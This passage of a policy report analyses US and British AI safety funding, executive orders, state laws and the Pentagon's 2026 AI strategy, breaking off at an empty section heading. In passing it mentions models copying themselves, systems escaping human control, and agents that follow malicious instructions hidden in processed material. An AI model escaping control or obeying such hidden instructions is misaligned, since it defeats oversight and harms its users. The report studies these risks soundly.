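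| US AI for science, July 2026 | $5 billion | Pledged | AI in federally backed research | Kovac |
| Alibaba, February 2025 | About $53 billion over three years | Announced | Cloud and AI equipment | Alibaba |
| InvestAI, February 2025 | €200 billion | Announced | Public money and private pledges | European Commission |
| British AI plan, June 2025 | £2 billion | Budgeted | Computing, investment and UK AISI | Civil Service World |
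| **Military AI** | | | | |
| Pentagon, fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion | Requested | Autonomous systems | The Pentagon |
| Pentagon, fiscal 2027 | $53.6 billion | Requested | All unmanned efforts, with upkeep and training | Task & Purpose |
| **Security and safety work** | | | | |
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Granted | Testing and standards | Federal Budget IQ |
| CAISI, fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Requested | The same | NIST |
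| UK AISI, 2025/26 | £66 million | Budgeted | Testing and research | DSIT |
| UK AISI, October 2026 | £120 million extra | Announced | The same, period not stated | HM Treasury |

### One ratio and its variants

The starkest comparison sets CAISI's budget against the companies' capital spending. Taking $10 million for fiscal 2026 and the middle of the four companies' plans, $730 billion, the share is

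10 million / 730,000 million = 0.0000137, or about 0.0014 percent.

That is one dollar for CAISI for every $73,000 of building. Comparing other figures gives very different ratios. The table below converts pounds at $1.33. Its last row uses the breakdown of Britain's October 2026 package in *Budget Bytes*, a summary by techUK, the technology industry's trade association.

| Security and safety money | Compared with | Share |
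|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026: $10 million | Four companies' plans for 2026: $730 billion | 0.0014% |
| CAISI and UK AISI, 2026: about $90 million | The same | 0.012% |
| CAISI, fiscal 2027 request: $27 million | Pentagon request for unmanned systems: $53.6 billion | 0.05% |
| UK AISI, four years: £240 million | British AI plan: £2 billion | 12% |
| CAISI, fiscal 2027 request: $27 million | NIST's whole AI programme: $73 million | 37% |
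| "AI security" in Britain's October 2026 package: £415 million | The whole package: about £700 million | 59% |

The last share is more than 40,000 times the first. The first share compares a public office's funding with private investment that Congress does not control, so it is a poor measure of a government's priorities. The last share uses a broad definition of AI security. The £415 million includes £165 million to detect and treat dangerous diseases and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in the country's computer systems. Both may protect Britain, but neither makes an AI system safer. If only the £120 million for UK AISI is counted, the share falls to 17 percent.

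The comparisons with company spending also leave out what the companies themselves spend on security and safety, which is unpublished. That figure could matter more than all the published ones, since even 1 percent of the four companies' planned $730 billion would be $7.3 billion, or 730 times CAISI's budget.

### What a small share can prove

Testing an AI system costs far less than building one, so a low share of spending does not prove neglect. NIST expects its extra $16 million to raise the number of test reports that CAISI publishes in 2027 from four to eight. Less than $2 million of the increase would go to equipment, while Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capital goods in a single quarter. A tester needs access to a finished model and enough computing power to run tests on it, which is much less than training the model took.

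Work left undone for lack of money would be better evidence. IFP argues that $15 million is too little for CAISI to do the work the administration assigned it in the AI Action Plan. IFP is campaigning for a bigger budget, but a NIST forecast partly supports its argument. NIST expects CAISI to publish four reports in a year without the increase, while Z.ai, Moonshot and Anthropic all released strong new models in June and July 2026 alone.

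The four companies' capital spending is set to rise by nearly 80 percent in 2026, while DSIT's original plan cut UK AISI's budget by 9 percent. If the government spread the additional £120 million over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute would have £100 million a year, one and a half times its 2025/26 budget. CAISI's budget would more than double if Congress agreed to the request.

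Other budgets also include some money for protection. The Pentagon's request for drones includes money for people who test them with the manufacturers, and NIST requested $85 million for its separate cybersecurity and privacy programme, $3 million less than the year before. Britain's October budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate AI agents that go out of control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

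### How much of the spending the rival explains

American officials cite foreign competitors when they ask for money to test AI, as well as when they ask for money to build it. NIST justifies CAISI's increase by the need for "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", and lists the study of Chinese models among the office's tasks. The House members who want more funding for NIST write of maintaining "the United States' edge". These appeals count against the simple claim that talk of a race takes money from safety work, but they are weak evidence of motive, since an agency that stands to lose half its budget has a strong reason to describe its work in terms the White House likes. NIST also wants $5 million of the increase for evaluations promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values", a goal more related to American politics than to China.

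The theory of races predicts that a government will protect its technology from a rival even while it cuts other checks. The budget for export controls fits this prediction. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, received $235 million in fiscal 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. For fiscal 2027, the committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million to protect advanced technologies "from foreign adversaries".

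GovExec's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026) reports that the administration proposed cutting about $707 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). That is 44 times the increase the administration wanted for CAISI. A government worried about Chinese hackers would be unlikely to start by cutting civilian cyberdefence. MeriTalk quotes the budget office as saying that CISA had been "more focused on censorship" than on protecting critical systems, so the stated motive is a domestic political dispute. Congress may well reject the cut.

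China has a clearer role in the military budget. The Pentagon announced Replicator, DAWG's forerunner, in 2023 as a way to counter China with large numbers of cheap drones, according to Defense One (2026). Jules Hurst, who is in charge of the Pentagon's finances, gave a broader reason when he presented the 2027 request, saying that drones are "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield". A country without a Chinese rival would have drawn the same lesson from recent wars, though it might have bought fewer drones.

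The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects Britain's recent funding with earlier security incidents during testing that involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Ministers also spoke of relying less on foreign technology, which would include American technology. In 2026 Britain budgeted about eight times as much for its institute as the United States did for CAISI. Perhaps a country with little chance of winning the AI race gives up less by being cautious, but Britain had also specialised in AI safety since it hosted the first international summit on the subject in 2023.

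Customer demand explains the companies' spending better than competition with China does. Google's cloud revenue grew by 103 percent in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, grew by 48 percent to $33.2 billion, according to Ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) also found strong demand for AI in the quarter's results. When Microsoft spent less than it had forecast, it blamed suppliers for delivering computing capacity late.

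Demand does not fully explain the spending. Some of the cloud revenue comes from AI developers that the same companies partly own. Finance.ua reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more in the quarter than their businesses brought in, and the large technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after the results. Spending so far above income suggests that the companies fear falling behind a competitor, more likely another American company than a Chinese one. Alibaba's plan comes to about $18 billion a year, while Amazon expects to spend $220 billion in 2026. Even allowing for lower costs in China, a company that only wanted to stay ahead of Alibaba could spend much less.

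Stargate is the clearest example of a private project presented as a national one. Trump announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025, the first full day of his second term, with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. OpenAI wrote that the project would "secure American leadership in AI" and help protect the national security of the United States and its allies. The companies and their investors, including the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, were to provide the money.

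Rivalry with China explains Trump's offer to help Stargate better than it explains the project itself. The Information reported in March 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft were discussing a supercomputer called Stargate that might cost $100 billion, and builders were at work on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, before Trump took office. OpenAI has since used the name for data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Norway. It would probably have wanted the computing power whatever China did. At the announcement, however, Trump called China a competitor and offered to use emergency declarations to help the companies build and get electricity.

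## The United States: from safety orders to "global dominance"

The day before he announced Stargate, President Trump revoked the main federal order on AI safety. When Joe Biden signed that order in October 2023, the argument that the United States must both keep ahead of China and test its AI systems properly was already several years old.

The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018, made that argument in its final report of March 2021. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The commissioners wrote that America "is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They wanted federal spending on non-military AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026. They also gave a chapter to "justified confidence" in AI systems, asked for better testing and evaluation, and wanted the government to affirm that only a human may authorise the use of nuclear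 weapons. The commissioners saw testing as part of competing with China, because commanders would not use a system they could not trust.

### What Biden required of developers

Biden's Executive Order 14110 ranged from civil rights to immigration. Its strictest demands fell on companies developing "dual-use foundation models", general models capable enough to pose a serious risk to security. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that lets the president direct industry for national defence. According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), these companies had to give the government three kinds of information:

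- their plans for training such models, and how they protected the training from sophisticated attackers;
- who held the weights, and how the company guarded them against intruders;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers play the part of an attacker or try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

Until NIST wrote guidance on red-team tests, companies were to report any such tests they had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, attempts to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

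The order set a provisional threshold that covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, roughly five times Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running continuously at that speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

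Companies had to report their test results, but the order set no pass mark and gave no official the power to stop a release. Biden aimed part of the order at foreign rivals, telling the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreigner who rented their computers to train a large model that might be useful for cyberattacks.

Much of this was unfinished when Biden left office. In September 2024, Commerce had proposed a permanent rule for quarterly reports, but it never finalized it. It had also set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, and OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not include other leading developers or provide for making the results public.

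### The revocation

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of others. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The new order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan to achieve this, and told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any of those actions that conflicted with the new policy.

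The order mentions neither China nor any other rival, and it does not explain how reporting test results had held American companies back. The specific problem it names is "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" in AI systems. The timing also suggests that China was not the main reason. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans had already promised to repeal Biden's order, which they said hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. DeepSeek released R1, the model that alarmed American investors, on the day of the revocation, and the stock market did not react until a week later.

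The formal models of a race predict that a government will drop checks that delay its developers but keep those that stop a rival from stealing their work. Trump dropped both kinds. One section of Biden's order required companies to report their test results and how they protected their model weights, and Trump's order did not replace it. A general dislike of regulation, or of Biden's policies, explains this better than fear of China.

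### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance explained the new policy abroad on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in a series of international meetings that had begun in Britain as a summit on AI safety. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said. He was there to talk about "AI opportunity" (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). His best-known line was that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He said winning it would take building, from power plants to chip factories.

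Vance took theft and hostile governments more seriously. He accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it to strengthen their armies, intelligence services and surveillance, according to Grabien's transcript, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. The American Bazaar reported that he also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft. Here, unlike in the January orders, the administration treated theft differently from safety, as the race models predict.

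The United States then refused to sign the summit's declaration. The declaration had little to do with safety, though Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) makes the refusal sound like a rejection of it. The signatories called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI (DW, 2025), but their few concrete commitments concerned access to AI, its energy use and its effect on jobs. China was among the 61 countries and regional blocs that signed. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the United States reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Britain also refused, partly because it thought the text did too little on national security. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, had urged countries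 not to sign because it found the text too vague.

Other governments were also losing interest in safety. President Macron had designed the summit to attract investment, and he announced commitments of more than €109 billion. CSIS found that safety had almost disappeared from the official documents and was discussed mainly at side events. Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. France and Britain were not trying to dominate the field, so an American wish to beat China can't be the only reason for this loss of interest.

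### From Safety Institute to CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the American institute's new name in June 2025, saying that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The old institute had defined safety broadly, to include public safety and individual rights. NIST had already dropped part of that definition before the renaming. Wired reported in March that NIST had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of scientists working with the institute, and had asked them to work on reducing ideological bias.

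CAISI kept the voluntary agreements with developers and remained responsible for testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It was instructed to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks. That focus covers models that can already find flaws in software, but it gives the office less reason to study dangers that researchers expect but have not yet seen, such as a system that escapes human control.

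CAISI's new duties also included comparing American and foreign models, tracking the international competition, and looking for back doors (hidden ways into a system) and foreign influence in rivals' AI. Lutnick's department also expected it to resist foreign regulation that the department considered a burden on American companies. The safety institute had become partly an office for monitoring China and defending American industry, although OpenAI and Anthropic still let its staff test their models.

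### The Action Plan of July 2025

Trump's advisers delivered their plan on 23 July 2025. *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) opens by stating that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The three officials who signed the introduction, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, compare this race to the space race and say that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. By that measure, having many companies and customers matters more than making one decisive invention, so the plan is closer to the race to spread AI than to the race for AGI. The introduction refers to "competitors" but does not name China.

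Vivek Chilukuri, one of the experts commenting in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), thought the aim of dominance conflicted with the plan's goal of having allies build on American technology. He thought talk of dominance would add to their fear of depending on it.

#### Cutting regulation

The plan first recommends removing rules. The White House science office was to ask businesses which federal regulations held AI back, and the budget office was to help agencies repeal them. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, was to review investigations begun under Biden and drop legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". NIST was to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its guide to managing AI risks.

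The plan also encourages open-weight models, partly because they could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value". The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025) connects this with DeepSeek's R1, which had revived the American debate about open models. The administration left each developer to decide whether to publish its weights, and the chapter on open models does not propose any test before publication. Competition with China seems to have weighed more here than in the revocation of Biden's order, since the plan promotes open release partly to gain influence abroad, even though nobody can undo such a release.

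#### Security and safety

The plan's security provisions are more substantial than its opening suggests. CAISI was to work with developers to test frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The plan justifies these tests by the rivalry, on the grounds that American models lead and their dangers are therefore "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon possess.

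It is frank about how little anyone understands the models. Engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes it risky to rely on one where lives are at stake. The plan therefore proposes a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on three problems:

- interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model;
- control, which means keeping its behaviour within limits that people set;
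- robustness, which means making it hold up when someone tries to trick it.

The stated purpose of this work is to let the government use AI more fully in national security, but a researcher worried about loss of control would want much the same work.

The plan calls for new technical standards for military and intelligence data centres, with the goal of resisting "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". Its firmest language is about biology. Companies make DNA to order, and a customer could try to obtain the parts of a dangerous virus. The plan would require every institution with federal research money to buy only from suppliers that check both the order and the customer. It calls for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", but no such requirement applies to the developers of frontier models.

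Specialists who favour safeguards welcomed much of this. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* for the Institute for Law & AI, praised the sections on testing, interpretability and protecting laboratories from theft, but said that the plan's value would depend on how officials carried it out. Nonnecke's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, an analysis from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the proposed evaluations as "akin to FDA approvals". That comparison is too generous, because the plan gives nobody the power to refuse approval to a model, as the Food and Drug Administration can to a drug.

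### The dispute over state laws

With few federal rules in place, states began writing their own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters such as Senator Ted Cruz argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down and help China.

The House vote is poor evidence that this argument had persuaded anyone. The ban was a short clause in Trump's large tax and spending bill, which passed by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known about the clause and would have voted against the bill because of it. The Senate voted on the ban separately on 1 July and removed it by 99 to 1. Many Republicans wanted to protect the powers of the states. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the effort to remove the ban, was worried about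 children and about musicians whose voices AI can imitate.

The Action Plan, released three weeks later, was milder. Agencies could limit AI funding to a state if its rules might make the money less effective, but the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. Bullock thought the plan wisely avoided a general ban and noted that states had hardly any federal AI money to lose. Chilukuri expected the amount to grow as AI spread through government. Nonnecke feared that the budget office would punish states for adopting stronger safety rules.

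In November 2025 Trump called for a single federal standard for AI and warned that without one "China will easily catch us in the AI race". When Republican leaders failed to put a ban on state AI laws into the annual defence bill, he signed an executive order on 11 December. The order describes the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and says that AI companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with laws on the list could lose part of their federal broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law overriding state rules, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

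An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and states had already begun to regulate AI themselves. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order. These developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and protect unreleased model weights, and must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

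New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order. The act imposes similar duties from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Republican-governed Texas passed a narrower law in June 2025 that forbids building AI systems for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging suicide.

California restored part of what Trump had revoked and went further by requiring companies to publish their safety plans. The leading developers already published such plans, and nobody has to wait for permission to release a model, so the law is not especially slow or expensive to comply with. That weakens the claim that it would let China win the AI race. The argument against having fifty different sets of state requirements is stronger, especially when they burden small companies, but the large-company provisions in California and New York mostly don't apply to small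 companies.

### The order of June 2026

In the spring of 2026 the administration began to change course because an American model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, alarmed officials with its ability to find and exploit software flaws. CIO Dive called the executive order that followed a "striking about-face". An earlier draft had provided for government reviews of up to 90 days, which technology executives and some of Trump's advisers thought too long. The White House called off a signing planned for May, according to WUSF's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

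Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It directs officials to devise classified tests of how well models can carry out or prevent cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Finally, a developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run power grids. WUSF described this as 30 days before public release, which would usually come after the release to partners.

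Developers can decline to take part, and the order says that the relevant section does not authorise compulsory licensing or a requirement to get permission before release. The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents this as the right balance between innovation and security. But the Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if large developers stayed out, if officials defined the covered models too narrowly or if 30 days proved too short to find the dangers.

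Biden's order called for test results on biological weapons and self-copying as well as cyberattacks, while Trump's dealt only with cyberattacks. Trump's order also moved authority away from CAISI, which it does not mention. The NSA's director must consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency, but makes the decision. The NSA knows more about cyberattacks and can use secret information about them, but outsiders will find it harder to check classified tests than the reports CAISI publishes.

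Fear of China does not seem to be the main force behind American policy. If it were, officials should have become less cautious as strong Chinese models appeared, but they asked for earlier access to American models because they had seen what one of those models could do. Concern about speed probably shortened the review from 90 days to 30, but officials may have worried about delaying any product, whoever the competitor was.

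### What the administration carried out

On the day it published the Action Plan, the White House released three executive orders. One sped up permits for data centres, another promoted exports of American AI, and the third told agencies to avoid ideologically biased models. None dealt with dangerous capabilities, and the main order on testing frontier models came more than ten months later.

| Security provision | What the plan proposed | Progress by July 2026 |
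|---|---|---|
| Tests of American models | CAISI tests frontier models with their developers | Voluntary tests continued; Trump ordered a separate classified process for cyber |
| Tests of Chinese models | CAISI looks for flaws, censorship and propaganda | CAISI published reports on DeepSeek and Moonshot models |
| Interpretability, control and robustness | DARPA leads a research programme | The June order did not include one; a memorandum told national security agencies to use controllable systems |
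| Secure data centres | Agencies write technical standards | The same memorandum told agencies to work with industry on protection |
| DNA orders | Federally funded institutions use only suppliers that screen | The White House missed its August 2025 deadline for new screening rules |
| Warnings about AI threats | Homeland Security runs a sharing centre | Trump ordered a clearinghouse for software flaws, led by the Treasury |

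CAISI's reports on Chinese models are the clearest success. In September 2025, CAISI found that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks for a user) built on DeepSeek's most secure model were twelve times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were processing. This work served both aims by warning users of a real weakness and giving them a reason to buy American models.

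The memorandum in the table is National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, it mainly directs national security agencies to adopt the most advanced models faster. It also requires the systems they adopt to be reliable, robust and controllable. This sets a standard for buyers, but the research in the Action Plan would still be needed to work out how to meet it.

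The delay over DNA screening is harder to explain, because this provision had the firmest wording. Under Biden's order, the White House had already written rules requiring federally funded scientists to buy DNA from suppliers that screen their customers. In May 2025 Trump gave his science office 90 days to revise or replace those rules, and the deadline passed without a new version. Competition with China is an unlikely cause, because screening DNA orders doesn't slow the training of language models.

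### Demoted or narrowed?

Critics can point to a loss of legal force. In 2024, federal rules required the largest developers to tell the government about their tests and how they protected model weights. After January 2025, most of the remaining federal measures were voluntary. Vance spoke of safety mainly as an obstacle, and the administration acted faster on permits and exports than on testing. CIO Dive reported that Democrats responded to the June 2026 order by noting that Trump's team had earlier rejected some of its main provisions.

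Defenders answer that the administration chose to focus on dangers it could identify. R Street, a free-market think tank, concluded that the plan made cybersecurity "a foundational priority". The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting models from attack. On this reading, officials dropped work on misinformation and discrimination, which they regarded as an excuse for censorship, and kept working on weapons, hacking and theft.

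The second reading describes the choice of subjects well but is less convincing about effort, because even the threats that officials took seriously received uneven support. The June order gave CISA, the civilian cyberdefence agency, several new tasks only months after the administration had proposed a deep cut to the agency's budget. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse it was to lead. Officials could still act forcefully in individual cases. The Congressional Research Service notes that they required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities, although the order had just ruled out a general permit system.

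That leaves companies unsure when the government will intervene, and the research service suggested that Congress consider how intervention affects their willingness to cooperate. It also asked whether Congress should keep testing voluntary or make some of it compulsory. By July 2026, one proposed law would have required evaluations before some AI models were used, and a separate draft covered security tests for frontier models.

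## The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026

The Pentagon can insist on tests without a new law because, as a customer, it can refuse any AI system it has not checked. On 9 January 2026, however, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to adopt AI faster and remove rules that slowed them down. The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025, published his six-page memorandum, in which he called for an "AI-first" force and presented the strategy as the military's part in Trump's policy of AI dominance.

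### A race in which "speed wins"

Hegseth expected military AI to remain a race for the foreseeable future and concluded that "speed wins". He did not name China or any other rival, but wrote that the United States already leads its adversaries in bringing AI into its armed forces. In Armstrong's model, a leader can give up some of its lead to take precautions. Hegseth's opposite conclusion makes sense if he expected the lead to disappear soon after the military slowed down.

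He wanted the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which runs the Pentagon's AI work, to track how quickly projects deployed new systems, how much people used them and what effect they had on missions. Usage and mission impact would largely decide which systems kept their funding. He did not ask for a count of errors or security breaches, though a bad record might show up under mission impact.

Hegseth also told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. AI researchers call a model aligned when it reliably does what people intend. If he meant this, he was accepting that some models will misbehave. Administrators call offices and policies aligned when they are consistent with one another, and Hegseth used the word that way when he told the CDAO to make sure that existing AI guidance "aligns with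 the directives" in his memorandum. If he meant this, he was only telling the armed services not to wait until everyone agreed. He may also have meant alignment with social values, since he went on to condemn models with ideological "tuning".

The sentences around the phrase are about learning speed and adoption rates, which slightly favours the administrative meaning. But whatever Hegseth meant, an official could quote the sentence to justify fielding a poorly tested model. In *The NDAA*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) read the sentence as a preview of how the department will weigh security risks against delay.

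### Authorizations, tests and waivers

Hegseth wanted to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, authorizations to operate, test and evaluation, contracting and hiring, as well as "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". This could mean removing obstacles to testing or treating testing itself as an obstacle to fielding AI, though the phrase "other policies that inhibit" suggests the latter. In a speech at SpaceX three days later, he said the department now treated barriers in these areas as "operational risks", according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

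An authorization to operate is an official's permission to run a system on a military network. The official examines security evidence, such as who can log in, where the data goes and which flaws are unfixed, and then accepts the remaining risk. Test and evaluation separately checks whether the system works, because a chatbot that is well protected against intruders could still give a commander the wrong grid reference.

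*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) explains that the Pentagon's 2024 manual divides AI testing into three stages. Testers examine the model alone, then the model as part of a larger system, and then the whole system in operational use. They must use data independent of the contractor's training data, because a model can do well on examples it has already seen. They can then build an "assurance case", an argument, backed by test results, that the system is trustworthy enough for a particular range of conditions.

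Courtney, a US Navy engineering officer, found that getting an authorization to operate routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services he studied. The Army may need a second authorization to take a system from its office network into the field. Some of this work is duplicated. If the Navy wanted to adapt a maintenance model that the Air Force had certified for aircraft engines, its testers would have to start over. Hegseth's remedy is reciprocity, where one office accepts another's decision. This can save months without lowering the standard.

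His other remedy was a monthly Barrier Removal Board that could waive any requirement not imposed by statute. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, was to set it up. A companion memorandum made Michael the department's only chief technology officer, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). He also receives the monthly reports on deployment speed. Michael therefore answers for speed while overseeing the waivers, which is one of the signs that security has become an afterthought. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, told WashingtonExec (2026) that Hegseth had not mentioned any compensating controls to replace the requirements that the board waives. He also did not require the board to give written reasons for its waivers or set an expiry date for them.

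The board still cannot waive an act of Congress. Hegseth also promised to work with other agencies on technical standards for secure data centres, wanted AI agents for office work to be "secure" as well as rapid, and told the CDAO to release data only in line with security guidelines. But the memorandum only partly fits the race models, in which a government keeps its guard against theft, because an authorization to operate itself protects against intruders.

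### What thirty days leave time to check

Hegseth told the CDAO to arrange with suppliers for "the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". He made this a primary criterion for future purchases, so a company that cannot meet it may lose the contract. He did not require the department to field every new model.

Thirty days is enough for some tests. UK AISI and CAISI published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills a week after the model's launch. Evaluators can run thousands of automated test questions in a day, but testing a system with soldiers in a realistic exercise takes much longer.

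If a system fails in a fraction *f* of its uses, the chance that it passes all of *n* independent trials is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Testers can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below *f* only if that chance is 5 percent or less. The table shows how many flawless trials they would need.

| Failure rate to rule out | Flawless trials needed | Time at 10 trials a day | Time at 1,000 trials a day |
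|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 3 days | Less than a day |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 30 days | Less than a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 300 days | 3 days |

With ten field trials a day, testers would need the whole month to rule out a failure rate of one in a hundred, which would leave no time for repairs. A single failure would mean they needed more trials. Automated trials are much faster, but they are a more realistic test of summarising documents than of choosing targets in bad weather while an enemy jams the radio. An enemy will also look for inputs that make a system fail, so a low average failure rate does not show that the system can withstand an attack.

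The Pentagon can gain time in two ways. It can start testing a model before its public release if the developer agrees, as Trump's order of June 2026 allows for models with strong cyber abilities. It can also authorise a platform once and then change the models on it, which Courtney thinks could work for the department's chatbot service, GenAI.mil. The second method would speed up authorisation, but testers would still have to find out how each new model behaves.

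### "Any lawful use"

AI companies' usage policies list what customers may not do. Hegseth wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Holland & Knight, a law firm that advises contractors, expected this to conflict with AI companies' safety rules and suggested that some companies might need separate products for the military.

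A good argument for the clause is that elected officials and the courts, unlike companies, answer for how the country fights. A commander also needs to know before an operation that the supplier will not object halfway through. But the clause removes a safeguard without replacing it, and the law has gaps. When Hegseth wrote his memorandum, no American statute banned autonomous weapons outright, and the main limits were in the Pentagon's own directive, which it can change.

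### Earlier rules and the test office

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, which required its systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Reliable" meant that the department would define what each system was for and test its safety and security for that use throughout its life. "Governable" meant that people could switch off a system that behaved in unintended ways. Hegseth announced at SpaceX that the days of "equitable AI" were gone and redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" systems that the military employs securely and within the law. He did not formally repeal the other four principles, but he told the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memorandum.

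Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik and colleagues explain that this does not mean a person must approve every shot. A commander may study the area, decide to launch the weapon and then let it operate alone. Senior officials normally review such a weapon before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for an urgent military need. Hegseth did not mention the directive, so it is unclear whether the new board could set it aside without such a waiver.

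President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 also told agencies to adopt AI faster so that the United States would stay ahead of its competitors. Its accompanying framework banned a few uses, such as removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. For other high-impact uses, agencies had to assess the risks and test the system under realistic conditions. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these steps for a particular system, but had to justify the waiver in writing. Because Biden and Hegseth both feared losing ground to a rival, this fear alone does not explain why Hegseth left out the safeguards on waivers.

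Hegseth had already weakened the department's testing oversight. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to report independently on whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He cited efficiency and said the change would save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still run their own tests, so the cut affected the people who check those tests, including the office that had written the 2024 manual on testing AI. Hegseth did not cite the AI race as a reason, and the cut came seven months before the memorandum, so it is better evidence of his attitude to oversight in general than of the race's effect on it.

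### The case for speed

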